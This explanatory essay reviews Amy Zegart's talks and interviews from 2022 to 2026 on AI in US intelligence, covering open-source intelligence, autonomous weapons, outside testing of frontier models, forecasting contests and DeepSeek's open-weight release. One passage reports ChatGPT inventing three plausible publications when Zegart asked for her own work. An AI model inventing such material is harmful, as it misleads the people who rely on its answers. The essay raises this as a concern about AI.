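# Amy Zegart's talks and interviews on AI and the future of intelligence, 2022 to 2026

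## The 2022 book interviews: spy agencies must adapt or fail

Amy Zegart is an American political scientist who studies US intelligence agencies and how new technology affects them. She is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, where she is also a professor of political science by courtesy. *Amy Zegart*, her profile at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), also lists her as an associate director there. Her best-known academic work is *Spying Blind* (2007), on the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001. She served on President Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff and advised George W. Bush's 2000 campaign on foreign policy. She sits on the boards of the Council on Foreign Relations, the investment manager American Funds/Capital Group, and the military contractor Kratos Defense & Security Solutions.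 Her Kratos seat is relevant to her 2022 argument that the Pentagon spends too little on AI.

The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies, among them the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. These agencies collect information and assess what it means, as Zegart explained to Peter Robinson in the Hoover Institution's *Are We Dumb About Intelligence?*, recorded on March 17, 2022. Either task can go wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, she told Robinson, the United States had few people on the ground after the weapons inspectors left, so its information became outdated. Analysts then wrongly assumed that Saddam Hussein was still doing what he had done before.

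Some of that information is public or sold commercially, such as news, social media and satellite images. Intelligence drawn from these sources is called open-source intelligence, and the agencies long gave it little weight. According to the National Security Institute's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a center for it only in 2005, after the 9/11 Commission called for better use of open sources. The center moved into the CIA ten years later.

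Zegart's book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* came out in February 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. She had planned to write a textbook, because a survey of her students at UCLA showed that most of what they knew about spying came from films and television. By the time she finished, technology had become the main subject. Her fullest spoken account of the argument was in an interview with West Point's Combating Terrorism Center a month before publication, in which she called the present an "adapt-or-fail moment" like 9/11. She and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, had already used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which getAbstract gives as "Why US Intelligence Agencies Must Adapt or Fail".

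Morell then interviewed her about the book. So did Michael McFaul, who directs a Stanford institute where she is a fellow, and Robinson, who works for Hoover. One of the West Point interviewers, Brian Fishman, had done research for her as an undergraduate. These were friendly interviews, so the challenges that did come up deserve more attention.

### The five "mores"

Zegart sums up the problem as five things that technology has increased: threats, speed, data, customers and competitors.

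Zegart's point about more threats is mainly that distance no longer protects countries. Oceans and military power kept the United States safe for most of its history, she told Robinson, but neither helps much in cyberspace. The country is one of the strongest actors there and also one of the most exposed, because its economy, government and public debate all run on open networks. She gave an example on IQT's *The Intersection* (2022), a podcast from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US spy agencies. North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures was a national security incident for the United States, but nobody noticed when North Korea's own internet went down, because the country had only 28 websites at the time.

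Zegart argues that threats move at the speed of networks while bureaucracy slows the agencies down, so collection, analysis and the decisions that depend on them must all get faster. Insiders can also betray secrets faster than before. In a highlight from the Morell conversation that appears in CBSN's *Author Amy Zegart on the future of American intelligence*, she contrasted Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who took years to pass documents to the Russians, with leakers like Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who needed minutes to access millions of pages.

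Zegart also pointed to the growth of data. The amount on Earth doubles about every two years, by the estimate she gave to both West Point and McFaul. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Surveilling the Future of American Intelligence*, she said that intelligence looks for needles in haystacks, and the haystacks are growing exponentially. Edwards (2026) supports this part of her diagnosis, reporting in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* that the Defense Intelligence Agency was expanding its use of AI to help analysts get through growing volumes of material.

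The new customers are people without security clearances. Zegart used Russia's interference in the 2016 election as an example. She told Sean Speer of the Canadian outlet The Hub that the agencies never saw the social media part of that campaign coming, and that the voters it targeted needed to know about it. The managers of power grids and the owners of technology platforms also need intelligence. An agency that has always written for a few cleared officials must now learn to write for the public. A few weeks after that interview, the Biden administration did something close to this when it declassified what it knew of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. Zegart admired the move because people are more likely to believe the truth if they hear it before the lie, she said on the IQT podcast.

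The last item, competitors, is the most important. Governments dominated the collection and analysis of information in the Cold War, but now anyone can do it. Russian soldiers who went into Ukraine in 2014 posted timestamped selfies in front of Ukrainian highway signs, and she told Speer that these were better intelligence than any secret. Commercial satellite images had recently revealed Chinese missile silos. While researching the book, she found a community of private experts who track nuclear programs, which she had expected only spy agencies to do.

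She also saw risks in this. Private sleuths can be wrong or deceived, and even their accurate work can do harm. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that the United States secretly armed Afghan rebels after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Soviets knew, and the Americans knew they knew, but both sides pretended otherwise, which helped keep the Cold War from escalating. A crowd of amateur fact-checkers would make that kind of pretense hard to keep up.

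She concluded from all this that the United States was losing its lead in intelligence. The evidence in the interviews is more mixed. By October she was describing the open-source world as a fairly benign place that American and allied companies and individuals dominate, though she expected this to change over 10 or 20 years. A competitor to the CIA in that world is often an asset to the country. When Robinson asked why America wasn't doomed, she listed lasting advantages: allies who share what they collect, values that move foreigners to risk their lives, an unmatched system of innovation, and a population that speaks the world's languages.

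### A nineteenth agency

When the West Point interviewers asked Zegart what she would do first if she were back in government, she named organization, strategy and talent. Talent worried her partly because AI researchers were leaving universities for industry. Her most definite proposal, on organization, was a new agency for open-source intelligence alone.

Zegart was reluctant to support a separate open-source agency because she had spent years studying poor coordination between agencies, and every added agency makes coordination harder. The history of air power persuaded her. By her account, air power got the attention it needed only when the Air Force became a separate service after World War II. Open-source units already existed inside the CIA and elsewhere, but she argued that "secret agencies will always favor secrets" and that a unit inside one would never get the money or standing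 it needed.

She told the Combating Terrorism Center that a separate agency would argue for open sources inside the government. Because its data would be unclassified, it could try out new software quickly. With offices in places like Austin, Denver and Portland, it could also hire people who don't want to live near Washington. Most important to her, it would give outside groups a point of contact. She thought the existing agencies were wrong to treat open source as "stuff" to gather rather than as organizations and volunteers with their own skills and motives. Her favorite example was Bellingcat, and she wanted the government to study how this investigative group controls the quality of what it publishes while relying on volunteers around the world.

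Her fear about coordination was reasonable, and the record since then supports it. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to pull the agencies together. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) supports that decision but also records that the director's office grew well beyond the staff of several hundred its designers had imagined. It also cites a 2011 complaint by the 9/11 Commission's chairs that the director's power over budgets and personnel was still "lamentably ambiguous". Since even an office created for coordination has had these problems, a nineteenth agency could easily make coordination harder.

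Congress has not created an open-source intelligence agency. Wikipedia's *National Open Source-Intelligence Agency* still described it in early 2026 as a proposal. The idea keeps finding advocates. The retired CIA executive William Usher argued for it in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency*, published in the CIA's own journal, because the organizers of a panel had asked him to take that side. Lawmakers have favored smaller steps. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would strengthen open-source work across the existing agencies, ExecutiveGov reported, and in August the committee recommended that the agencies "professionalize" it.

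Even small steps have met resistance from the agencies themselves, as she predicted. Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* (2025) describes a dispute over a House proposal that would have made each agency appoint a senior official for open-source work. A supporter of the measure said that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, wanted an exemption. A Senate aide said that the Defense Department as a whole was opposed. Nobody gave reasons on the record, and Defense One could only guess that the opponents were worried about missions, budgets and legal authority. Still, their opposition is roughly what one would expect if secret agencies favor secrets over open sources.

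In the West Point interview, Zegart was asked whether senior leaders would accept advice based on public sources. She answered with a remark by Sue Gordon, a former deputy to the Director of National Intelligence, that intelligence "steals presidents' decision space", because it often tells them that events are moving in ways they dislike and can't control. Zegart said officials therefore need to be taught what intelligence can do and should be partners in reforming it. That is probably right, but it addresses bad news rather than public sources. She gave a better answer in her talk with Speer. When she visited the underground bunker of Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear weapons, she asked what the staff did about Twitter and found that they displayed it on the giant screens next to the classified feeds.

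She also told Speer that secrets were worth less than they used to be. The celebrated American intelligence success over the Ukraine invasion is mixed evidence for this. In March she credited it to several kinds of human and technical collection, which are largely secret. In October she agreed when the host of the IQT podcast said that much of the intelligence had come from open sources, which made it easier to publish. The two accounts can both be partly true.

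### Analysts, machines and friction

Zegart wanted agencies to use far more AI, but she was sure that it would not replace analysts. She wanted machines to handle pattern recognition, which they do better than people, and analysts to concentrate on judging intentions, where people are still better. For example, she told the Combating Terrorism Center that an algorithm should search satellite images for surface-to-air missile sites so that analysts can spend their time thinking about what the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, intends to do with them.

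The hunt for Osama bin Laden, which she discussed in several interviews for other reasons, shows why the rule is attractive. Everything in bin Laden's past pointed to a mountain hideout with many guards and no family. He was living in a Pakistani town with his family and hardly any guards, and the CIA's analysts had to discard one sensible assumption after another to find him. A system trained only on his earlier habits would have kept searching the mountains.

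Her own suggestions don't keep to the rule that humans should judge intentions, however. She proposed to McFaul an "algorithmic red team", a rival group made up only of algorithms, which would combine data and forecast what Vladimir Putin would do in Ukraine. Human analysts would then compare their own forecast with it and, she hoped, improve. Such a forecast depends on Putin's intentions, so machines would be helping with the work the rule leaves to humans. This approach seems more durable than the rule. Zegart offered no test of the claim that machines judge intentions poorly, and her example was software that finds objects in pictures. She also made the claim before the public release of large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can analyse a leader's speeches and generate arguments about motives. By July 2026 the House committee's bill included money for wider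 access to frontier models, the most capable of these systems, for intelligence collection and cyber operations.

For the military, she drew a different line, between administrative work and combat. She said the Pentagon should begin with logistics, maintenance, travel and personnel, where AI could save enormous effort without first requiring a debate about killer robots. She wanted no friction there, but in combat she wanted "productive friction", a deliberate pause between what a machine can do at speed and what a commander decides, long enough to consider law and ethics, at least until norms had settled.

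This is hard to reconcile with the second "more". If threats move at network speed and decisions have to keep up, pausing has a drawback, and an opponent who doesn't pause may gain an advantage. Zegart didn't say how long the pause should last or who could waive it.

Zegart also criticized US spending on AI. She said it was small next to the half a billion to a billion dollars the country was paying for a single bomber. Much of it was badly spent, she argued, because most of the money went to a handful of big contractors whose strength is hardware, and start-ups couldn't get in. She said "fast" meant a month in Silicon Valley, a year to a venture capitalist and a decade in the Pentagon.

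### Against a treaty, and the lesson of move 37

In answer to a question from the West Point interviewers, Zegart said that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding, would not need an international treaty with verification.

Zegart doubted that governments could agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, or on degrees of autonomy. A nuclear missile, for example, could arguably count because it cannot be called back after launch. She also saw no incentive for other states to comply. She thought a treaty would therefore express an aspiration without changing what anyone built. It might even do harm, because signing it would feel like progress and would take pressure off governments that ignore ethics. She compared it to diplomats still talking about a "free and open internet" long after China and Russia closed off their own. She preferred that democracies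 first agree among themselves on what they will and won't do, then bring in other countries.

Governments have since moved somewhat the other way: in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting international rules on such weapons.

The interviewers then asked whether democracies that restrain themselves would lose to rivals with looser ethics. Zegart replied that this was the wrong way to see it, because some uses of autonomy leave both sides worse off. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted an accidental nuclear war, so they worked out measures to make one less likely. She thought autonomous systems had created a similar shared interest in keeping crises from escalating.

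Her example was the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where a human expert would not have. As Zegart tells it, Lee left the room for 15 minutes, and the commentators called the play "not a human move". The move, which most people found amazing, alarmed her.

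A similar episode could occur in a military crisis. One side's forces do something strange because an algorithm advised or ordered it. Analysts on the other side try to work out what a person would want to achieve by it, as people have always done with opponents, but no explanation fits. They can assume the worst, or they can consult their own algorithm, which was trained on different data and might make different errors. Whatever they do next becomes an input to the first side's system. Zegart pointed out to the Combating Terrorism Center that humans have often blundered into war while doing their best to understand other humans, and in a crisis shaped by algorithms even that much understanding would be missing.

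The comparison is imperfect and in some ways understates the danger. Lee knew AlphaGo's goal, because both players were trying to win the same game under the same rules, and he could see every stone. In a crisis, the opponent's goal is uncertain. Move 37 also turned out to be a good move, whereas a baffling maneuver by a military system could be brilliant or a malfunction, and the other side would have no quick way to tell which. Such systems are also a problem for Zegart's division of labor, because an analyst who is good at reading Kim Jong-un's intentions may be no use against a machine that has nothing like intentions.

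She saw some hope in the fear that move 37 provokes. If it scares Beijing as much as it "scares the pants off" her, the two governments have something to discuss, and each might limit its own use of autonomy out of self-interest. This only partly answers the interviewers, because it covers weapons that endanger both sides but not a weapon that helps one side win battles without making a crisis harder to control. With that second kind of weapon, the rival with fewer scruples keeps its advantage. Her objection about definitions would also apply to these talks, although two governments can discuss a particular dangerous practice without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means.

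### Judging secret agencies from outside

Fishman asked whether intelligence agencies really fail more often than private companies do. Zegart said she didn't know which had the better record, only that the agencies examine their mistakes far more seriously than companies do. She conceded that friends inside the agencies had "beaten up" on her for studying failures and neglecting successes, and she called the criticism fair. But she argued that outsiders can't get a representative sample, because successes stay secret while failures become public. The House Intelligence Committee made a similar point in 2026 about the terrorist plots that agencies disrupt. Zegart had tried to correct the imbalance by giving the bin Laden operation a large place in the book, though one well-documented success isn't a representative sample either.

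Robinson opened by presenting the fall of Kabul in 2021 as an intelligence failure. Zegart disagreed. The CIA had been more pessimistic about the Afghan government than the military had, and she considered the disaster a policy failure. Robinson then asked how anyone could trust people who operate in secret with budgets that outsiders barely see. Public trust matters for AI as well, because Zegart had told the West Point interviewers that agencies could not gather more data for their AI systems, least of all data on Americans, unless the public trusted the oversight.

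She answered that Congress has to oversee the spy agencies but does it badly. Voters don't reward members for the work. Members must read classified material in secure rooms, away from their offices and staff, so they often don't do the reading. She added that Congress has more experts on powdered milk than on intelligence. She advised the House to abolish term limits on its intelligence committee, because members have to leave just as they have learned the acronyms. But seven months later, on the IQT podcast, she disputed Hollywood's picture of spy agencies as rogue elephants and said that a "robust oversight regime" was in place.

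## The November 2023 interview: too little AI, too much AI, and who tests the models

In November 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, Stanford HAI published an interview with Zegart, who had recently become one of the institute's associate directors. The interviewer, Dylan Walsh, prompted her several times with her earlier statements, so part of the conversation repeats what she said in 2022, including her points about the growth of data and competition from people outside the government. She added that government officials admitted that a handful of Twitter accounts were using satellite images to track troops and publishing faster than the government.

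Zegart had given Congress the same diagnosis that February. In *Intelligence Community Reform with Think Tank Leaders* (2023), her written statement to the House Intelligence Committee, she went through the five "mores" and argued again for a nineteenth agency. Her best example of overload was a soldier in the Middle East who counted the classified intelligence emails he received in 2020 and reached 10,000 in 120 days.

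Large language models were the new subject. A few months before the HAI interview, she told a student in Cortina (2023), *Interview with Professor Amy Zegart*, that she had asked ChatGPT to name five things she had written. Two were real, but ChatGPT had invented the other three, with titles and arguments so believable that she wondered whether she had written them and forgotten. She worried that such systems would make deception easy and convincing on a large scale, that their makers had released them before understanding the risks, and that people would use them as a substitute for judgment.

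In November 2023 Zegart told Walsh that only "a tiny handful of large corporations" could build frontier models. In 2022 she had mainly wanted the government to buy more from technology companies, but now she was also concerned about their power.

Walsh asked whether agencies might take people out of the work too much or rely too heavily on AI tools. Zegart replied that she often joked about two AI problems in intelligence, "not enough AI" and "too much AI", and that the second got too little attention.

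### Not enough AI

The first problem is that analysts have more data than they can read, while software that could help them goes unused. In *The future of cybersecurity*, a Stanford Engineering podcast from May 2024, Zegart described an experiment in which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had a human team and an AI system search a huge area for surface-to-air missile sites. Both were about 90 percent accurate, but the AI was 80 times faster. The experiment was already several years old by then, which supports her view that agencies are held back less by a lack of useful tools than by their inability to adopt them.

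She gave Walsh two reasons for this. The technical reason is that each of the 18 agencies runs its own custom-made systems, so somebody would have to label and combine all that data before an algorithm could search across it. The cultural reason is that the technology comes mostly from outside the government and takes over some tasks from analysts completely, which many of them find unsettling. She said bureaucracies are good at doing the same thing the same way every time, which makes them fair but slow to adapt. The agencies would have to change how they buy technology and train people to use it, and couldn't just "add a little AI and stir".

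Zegart also suggested that AI could help agencies learn what policymakers want, including what they read and which formats suit them. This is risky because officials dislike bad news, as she had noted in 2022, and an algorithm that learned their tastes might give them less of it.

### Too much AI

Zegart's first worry about overuse was that AI would lead analysts "to count too much on things that can be counted". She said AI works best with quantifiable data, but many of the most important signs aren't quantifiable, such as morale inside an army, corruption inside a regime and a leader's mood. Software can count an army's tanks, for instance, but the count won't show whether the crews will fight or whether a corrupt officer has sold the spare parts. A leader's mood might decide whether the tanks move. An analyst who has an exact tank count but only a vague impression of morale will be tempted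 to give the count too much weight.

This describes the AI of a few years earlier better than it describes large language models, which work on text and so can analyze soldiers' letters or a leader's speeches without anyone first turning the text into scores. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, lists the ability to absorb huge and varied collections of text as one of their possible advantages over people. But models can't use information that was never written down, and soldiers in a dictatorship have good reasons to keep low morale out of their letters. People find these things hard to judge too, as the CIA's disagreement with the military over Afghanistan showed.

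Her second worry was that AI tools are good "if the future looks like the past" and don't help much if it doesn't. Intelligence analysts often have to look for what she called discontinuous change, which would include a coup or a surprise invasion. Nine months earlier she had told Congress that private companies were using AI to predict political instability and military exercises "with high accuracy". Both statements can be true because governments rarely fall, so a model that always predicts survival will be highly accurate but miss every collapse.

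Forecasting contests offer a partial test, and AI has improved at them quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters, on a scale where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won. The AI team scored about −20 in the second quarter of 2025. In early 2026 it scored −1.25, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

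A second contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. One ranked higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on or forecast future events. Those questions often concern novel, one-off events, the kind Zegart had expected AI to fail to predict.

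Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the result in *Not So Fast* because the human scores came from a single round in 2024, a weakness the institute acknowledges. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), raises a problem more relevant to Zegart's claim. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price, and none of them, human or machine, had reliably beaten it. A system that starts from other people's forecasts hasn't shown that it can predict a sudden change on its own.

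Zegart's broad claim was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date, because AI does help with many questions about new events. A narrower version still holds, because forecasters earn most of their points by knowing that things usually stay the same. In its standard instructions, Metaculus even tells its own AI systems to put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". The contests also supply the questions, so their scores don't measure the ability to think of the right question, which an analyst has to do first to prevent a surprise.

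### Companies that grade their own homework

Walsh later asked Zegart which ethical questions mattered most to her, and she named three. The first was who controls frontier models. Companies were deciding for themselves which risks to look for and what to do about them, which she compared to "having students grade their own homework". She wanted people outside the company that built a model to test it before its release. She proposed giving this job to universities and places like HAI, which was her own institute and stood to gain from the idea.

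She argued this more fully on the 2024 podcast and described three options. Regulation, she said, might damage innovation. Doing nothing would leave the companies to enforce their own rules, and she joked that people who broke OpenAI's rules during the presidential election would go to "OpenAI jail". She preferred the third option, which was for the government to fund independent researchers and the computing power, mostly specialized chips, that they need to study AI models. She said Princeton was excited to be buying 300 Nvidia chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000. She praised Britain for setting up its AI Safety Institute and said the United States was behind.

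Universities have too few chips to build frontier models, but they may still be able to test them, because testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it. Testers also need access to the model before its release, which the company can refuse, and some way to get their findings acted on. A university lab that finds a dangerous flaw may be able to do little except report it, so her preferred option probably needs some of the regulation she was wary of.

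Several people discussed these questions at the launches of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which Zegart co-chairs. The Review explains ten fields of technology to policymakers. It grew out of a visit by Senator Mark Warner, who asked what Stanford was thinking about emerging technology.

At the Washington launch in January 2024, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of HAI, said the public needed an independent source to grade the homework, "using Amy's language", according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. Li wanted large public investment because no American university could train a model like ChatGPT. She seemed more comfortable with regulation than Zegart was, as long as existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration handled AI within their own fields.

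Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, took a very different view at the Stanford launch, a week after the HAI interview. In the Hoover Institution's *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review* (2023), he criticized the principle that inventors must prove a technology harmless before they release it, saying it would have stopped fire, the wheel and electricity. He wasn't answering Zegart, whose proposal was milder because testers can look for dangers without demanding proof that there are none. He also said the big questions about technology were "too important to be left to the technologists", which is close to her complaint.

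Warner was one of the few people in these talks who disagreed with Zegart to her face. At the Washington launch, she told him that data and technical knowledge are unlike older sources of power such as oil and steel, because "once it's in the wild, you can't bring it back". Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, rejected the premise and thought it defeatist to say that guardrails were impossible after release. He said that Americans drove cars for decades before the government set safety rules, and that the government had also managed to regulate radio frequencies. But he admitted that Congress had been "dreadful" at fixing social media later, and Zegart didn't press the point.

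They were partly talking about different things. A government can regulate how people use a technology long after its release, as it did with cars, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so testing that model after release may be too late.

### Room to break the rules

Zegart's second ethical concern was keeping people and ethics at the center when the government uses AI for intelligence or war. She seemed fairly relaxed about this. The Defense Department had had ethical principles for years, she said, and agencies were usually "very transparent" about the issue, though academics should keep asking tough questions. She was harder on the companies, but a department that writes its own principles and judges its own compliance is also evaluating its own work, and outsiders can see less of a classified program than of a commercial chatbot.

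Her third concern was decision-making in a crisis that could end in nuclear or financial catastrophe. She told Walsh that "AI is very good at following the rules," while people are good at violating them, and that breaking a rule often prevents disaster in a crisis. She wanted to make sure that people would still be able to do that.

She gave no example, but one famous case is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided it was a false alarm and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes three Cold War crises in which a person's judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, but warns against assuming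 that people will always show restraint.

We can't learn from such stories how often breaking the rules helps. Petrov is a hero because he was right, and an officer who broke the rules and was wrong could have started a war. Some of the rules exist to stop people from launching weapons without orders. Her argument is stronger if people can always refuse or delay an attack but can't start one on their own.

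The claim that AI follows rules is weaker. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) lists two methods for building AI for nuclear decisions, and only one is rules-based. Systems that learn from data, like ChatGPT, can depart from their instructions, as Zegart found when she asked for her own publications and got three that didn't exist. Even a machine that obeys every rule can be unpredictable. Move 37, her example from 2022, was legal in Go but still astonished the commentators. Her conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, though, because unpredictability is another good reason to let people overrule machines.

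Time is a more serious difficulty. In her statement to Congress, Zegart said that John F. Kennedy had 13 days to deal with the Cuban missile crisis and George W. Bush had 13 hours on September 11, while a president today might have 13 minutes or 13 seconds. Nobody can think carefully in 13 seconds about whether to break a rule. AI may also lead a person who keeps the final decision to make a worse one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making it more likely that people will.

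In May 2024 Zegart also told the podcast's host, Russ Altman, that the United States and China should hold serious talks about guardrails for AI in nuclear command and the financial system, where they have common interests. In 2022 she had likewise preferred talks based on shared fears to a general treaty. An agreement to slow down both sides' systems could give people time to overrule a machine, but each government would have trouble checking that the other had kept to it.

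## The July 2025 DeepSeek conversation: why she changed her mind about caution

In January 2025 a Chinese start-up called DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as good at reasoning tasks as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models, and let anyone download it. The company had said that V3, the model underneath R1, cost only $6 million to train. Investors began to doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or $600 billion. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) describes this as the largest one-day loss of any company in US history. The paper adds that experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars, and that DeepSeek itself said the $6 million covered only the final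 training run.

On July 2, 2025, Zegart discussed DeepSeek on the podcast *China Considered* (Hoover Institution, 2025) with Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist who had worked in the Commerce Department under Biden. The two are friends and agreed about most things, but Economy doubted that American companies should give their technology away. Zegart replied that DeepSeek had changed her mind about caution.

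### Why DeepSeek mattered

Zegart gave four reasons for changing her mind. Washington had wrongly believed that the United States was far ahead in large language models. The race with China was "to adopt, not invent". Open models might win. The people who built R1 had not trained in the United States.

The American lead was indeed short. R1 came out 130 days after a closed model on public sale had reached the same score, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

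Zegart used "adopt, not invent" to mean that DeepSeek had not made a major engineering breakthrough. It knew OpenAI's model existed and reproduced its performance with less money and compute. DeepSeek's model was cheap or free, so it could spread through poorer countries while American companies competed to be first with the next model. She was more careful here than in the white paper, where she and Johnston credited R1 with surpassing benchmarks set by US companies, although DeepSeek had claimed only to match o1.

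### A near miss

Zegart worries about what she calls strategic technical surprise, a rival's advance that the US government doesn't see coming and may not be able to match. She called DeepSeek a near miss. By her account, it surprised the CIA as well as the markets, but OpenAI already had an equally good model, so the US had not fallen behind.

A couple of weeks after the news broke, she learned at a meeting at HAI that none of Stanford's AI faculty had been surprised. They had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years. At a meeting in Southern California, Economy and other China specialists were surprised, but the people from AI companies weren't.

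This fits Zegart's 2022 argument about open sources. DeepSeek had posted four technical papers on a public website in the year or so before R1. In the May 2024 paper, the company reported cutting training costs by 42.5 percent compared with its earlier model. The government could learn this without a spy, as long as someone read the paper and recognized that it mattered. However, Zegart gave no evidence of what the CIA knew. The Stanford faculty told her afterwards that they had expected it, but following a company for two years is not the same as predicting that it will catch up with OpenAI.

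### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. DeepSeek released its weights and described its methods but kept its training data secret. Zegart mentioned the suspicion that it had trained on the output of American models. If it did, she was wrong to say earlier in the conversation that DeepSeek had no access to anything OpenAI did.

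Most American companies kept their weights and methods secret to protect their lead, which Zegart called "a failing strategy". Economy asked why talented young Americans couldn't copy DeepSeek's model, improve it and compete again. Zegart said they were already doing so. The United States used to be the country that favored open research, and it bothered her that American academics now turned to Chinese models because they could take those apart, while American companies wouldn't let employees talk about their work.

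Economy pointed out that Meta's models were open and asked whether it wasn't fine for some companies to share and others not. She also thought the United States should protect its intellectual property, since it had often been too willing to share technology and China had sometimes just taken it. Zegart agreed that these concerns were legitimate, as was the fear that an unsafe model couldn't be recalled after its release. But she said Meta was the only major American company with anything like an open-weight model.

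Even that exception lapsed for a time. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open, which Chen (2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*) described as a reversal. Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Amazon followed on December 1 with an open-weight model called Ergo. American companies have therefore ended up roughly where Economy thought they might, with some models open and others closed.

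The best open-weight model in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, so the leader is still Chinese, though it isn't DeepSeek's. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. By Raschka's measure, Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 only because 29 more days had passed. Ergo was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so open models were already close to the frontier before DeepSeek.

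The real gap may be wider than these scores suggest. Amazon (2026) compared several models on DeepSWE, a public coding test, and on private software tasks that it keeps out of training data. Kimi scored 77.9 on the public test but 58.6 on the private tasks, while Anthropic's closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 75.2 and 78.7. Amazon's own model, Ergo, scored 65.4 on the private tasks, the best result for an open-weight model. Amazon chose the tasks, so Ergo's lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion, but Amazon had no reason to favor Anthropic's model over its own.

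Zegart was right that open models would matter and that China would be strong in them. But it is hard to call secrecy a failing strategy when the most capable models are still closed.

### From caution to speed

Zegart described her change of mind in a reply to Economy about intellectual property. She said AI "naturally diffuses". Governments can guard nuclear material, but much of the ability to build AI is inside people's heads. She used to lean toward "pausing, protecting" but now thought that was misguided. She said that if the technology was going to get out anyway, the United States should race to stay ahead, set the standards and work out the guardrails. She feared that American companies were so busy trying to beat one another that they would lose to Chinese ones.

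She didn't say which policies she was giving up. In earlier interviews she had asked for outside testing before release and for deliberate pauses in combat, and she withdrew neither request. In January 2024 she had told Senator Warner she was worried that nobody could bring such technology back once it was in the wild. Eighteen months later she used the same point to argue for moving faster.

Diffusion is a good argument against relying on secrecy for long, but a much weaker one for speed. If a rival can match each advance in about four months, the leader stays ahead for only about four months each time, and moving faster also speeds up the rival. By Zegart's own account, DeepSeek knew what to aim for because OpenAI had already done it. She therefore needs another reason to think that being first matters, and the one she offered was that the leader can set standards and norms. But if the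 race is really about adoption, that influence may go to whoever makes the most widely used models, and those could be cheap copies released later.

Nobody can recall a model after its weights are released, which makes the weeks before release more important and is also a reason not to rush. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured Kimi's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Someone with the weights might be able to train that skill back in. Still, Moonshot is based in China, the country Zegart wants to outrun, and it took this precaution while continuing to compete.

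The contrast with nuclear material also leaves out chips, which are physical objects that governments can try to control. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends checking the location of AI chips and tightening controls on the advanced memory they need, so that scarce supplies don't reach unauthorized users. The United States has a strong position. It had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In support of Zegart's view, Phenomenal World (2025) argued that American chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

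Chips also limit what people can do with a model once they have it. Kimi has about three trillion parameters (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), far too many for an ordinary computer. Smaller models spread more easily. Muse Spark Open is less than a third of that size, and Meta advertises it for high-end Apple desktops in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). So governments may be able to slow the spread of the most capable systems even if they can't stop it, and a delay of a year or two could be worthwhile if people used it to prepare.

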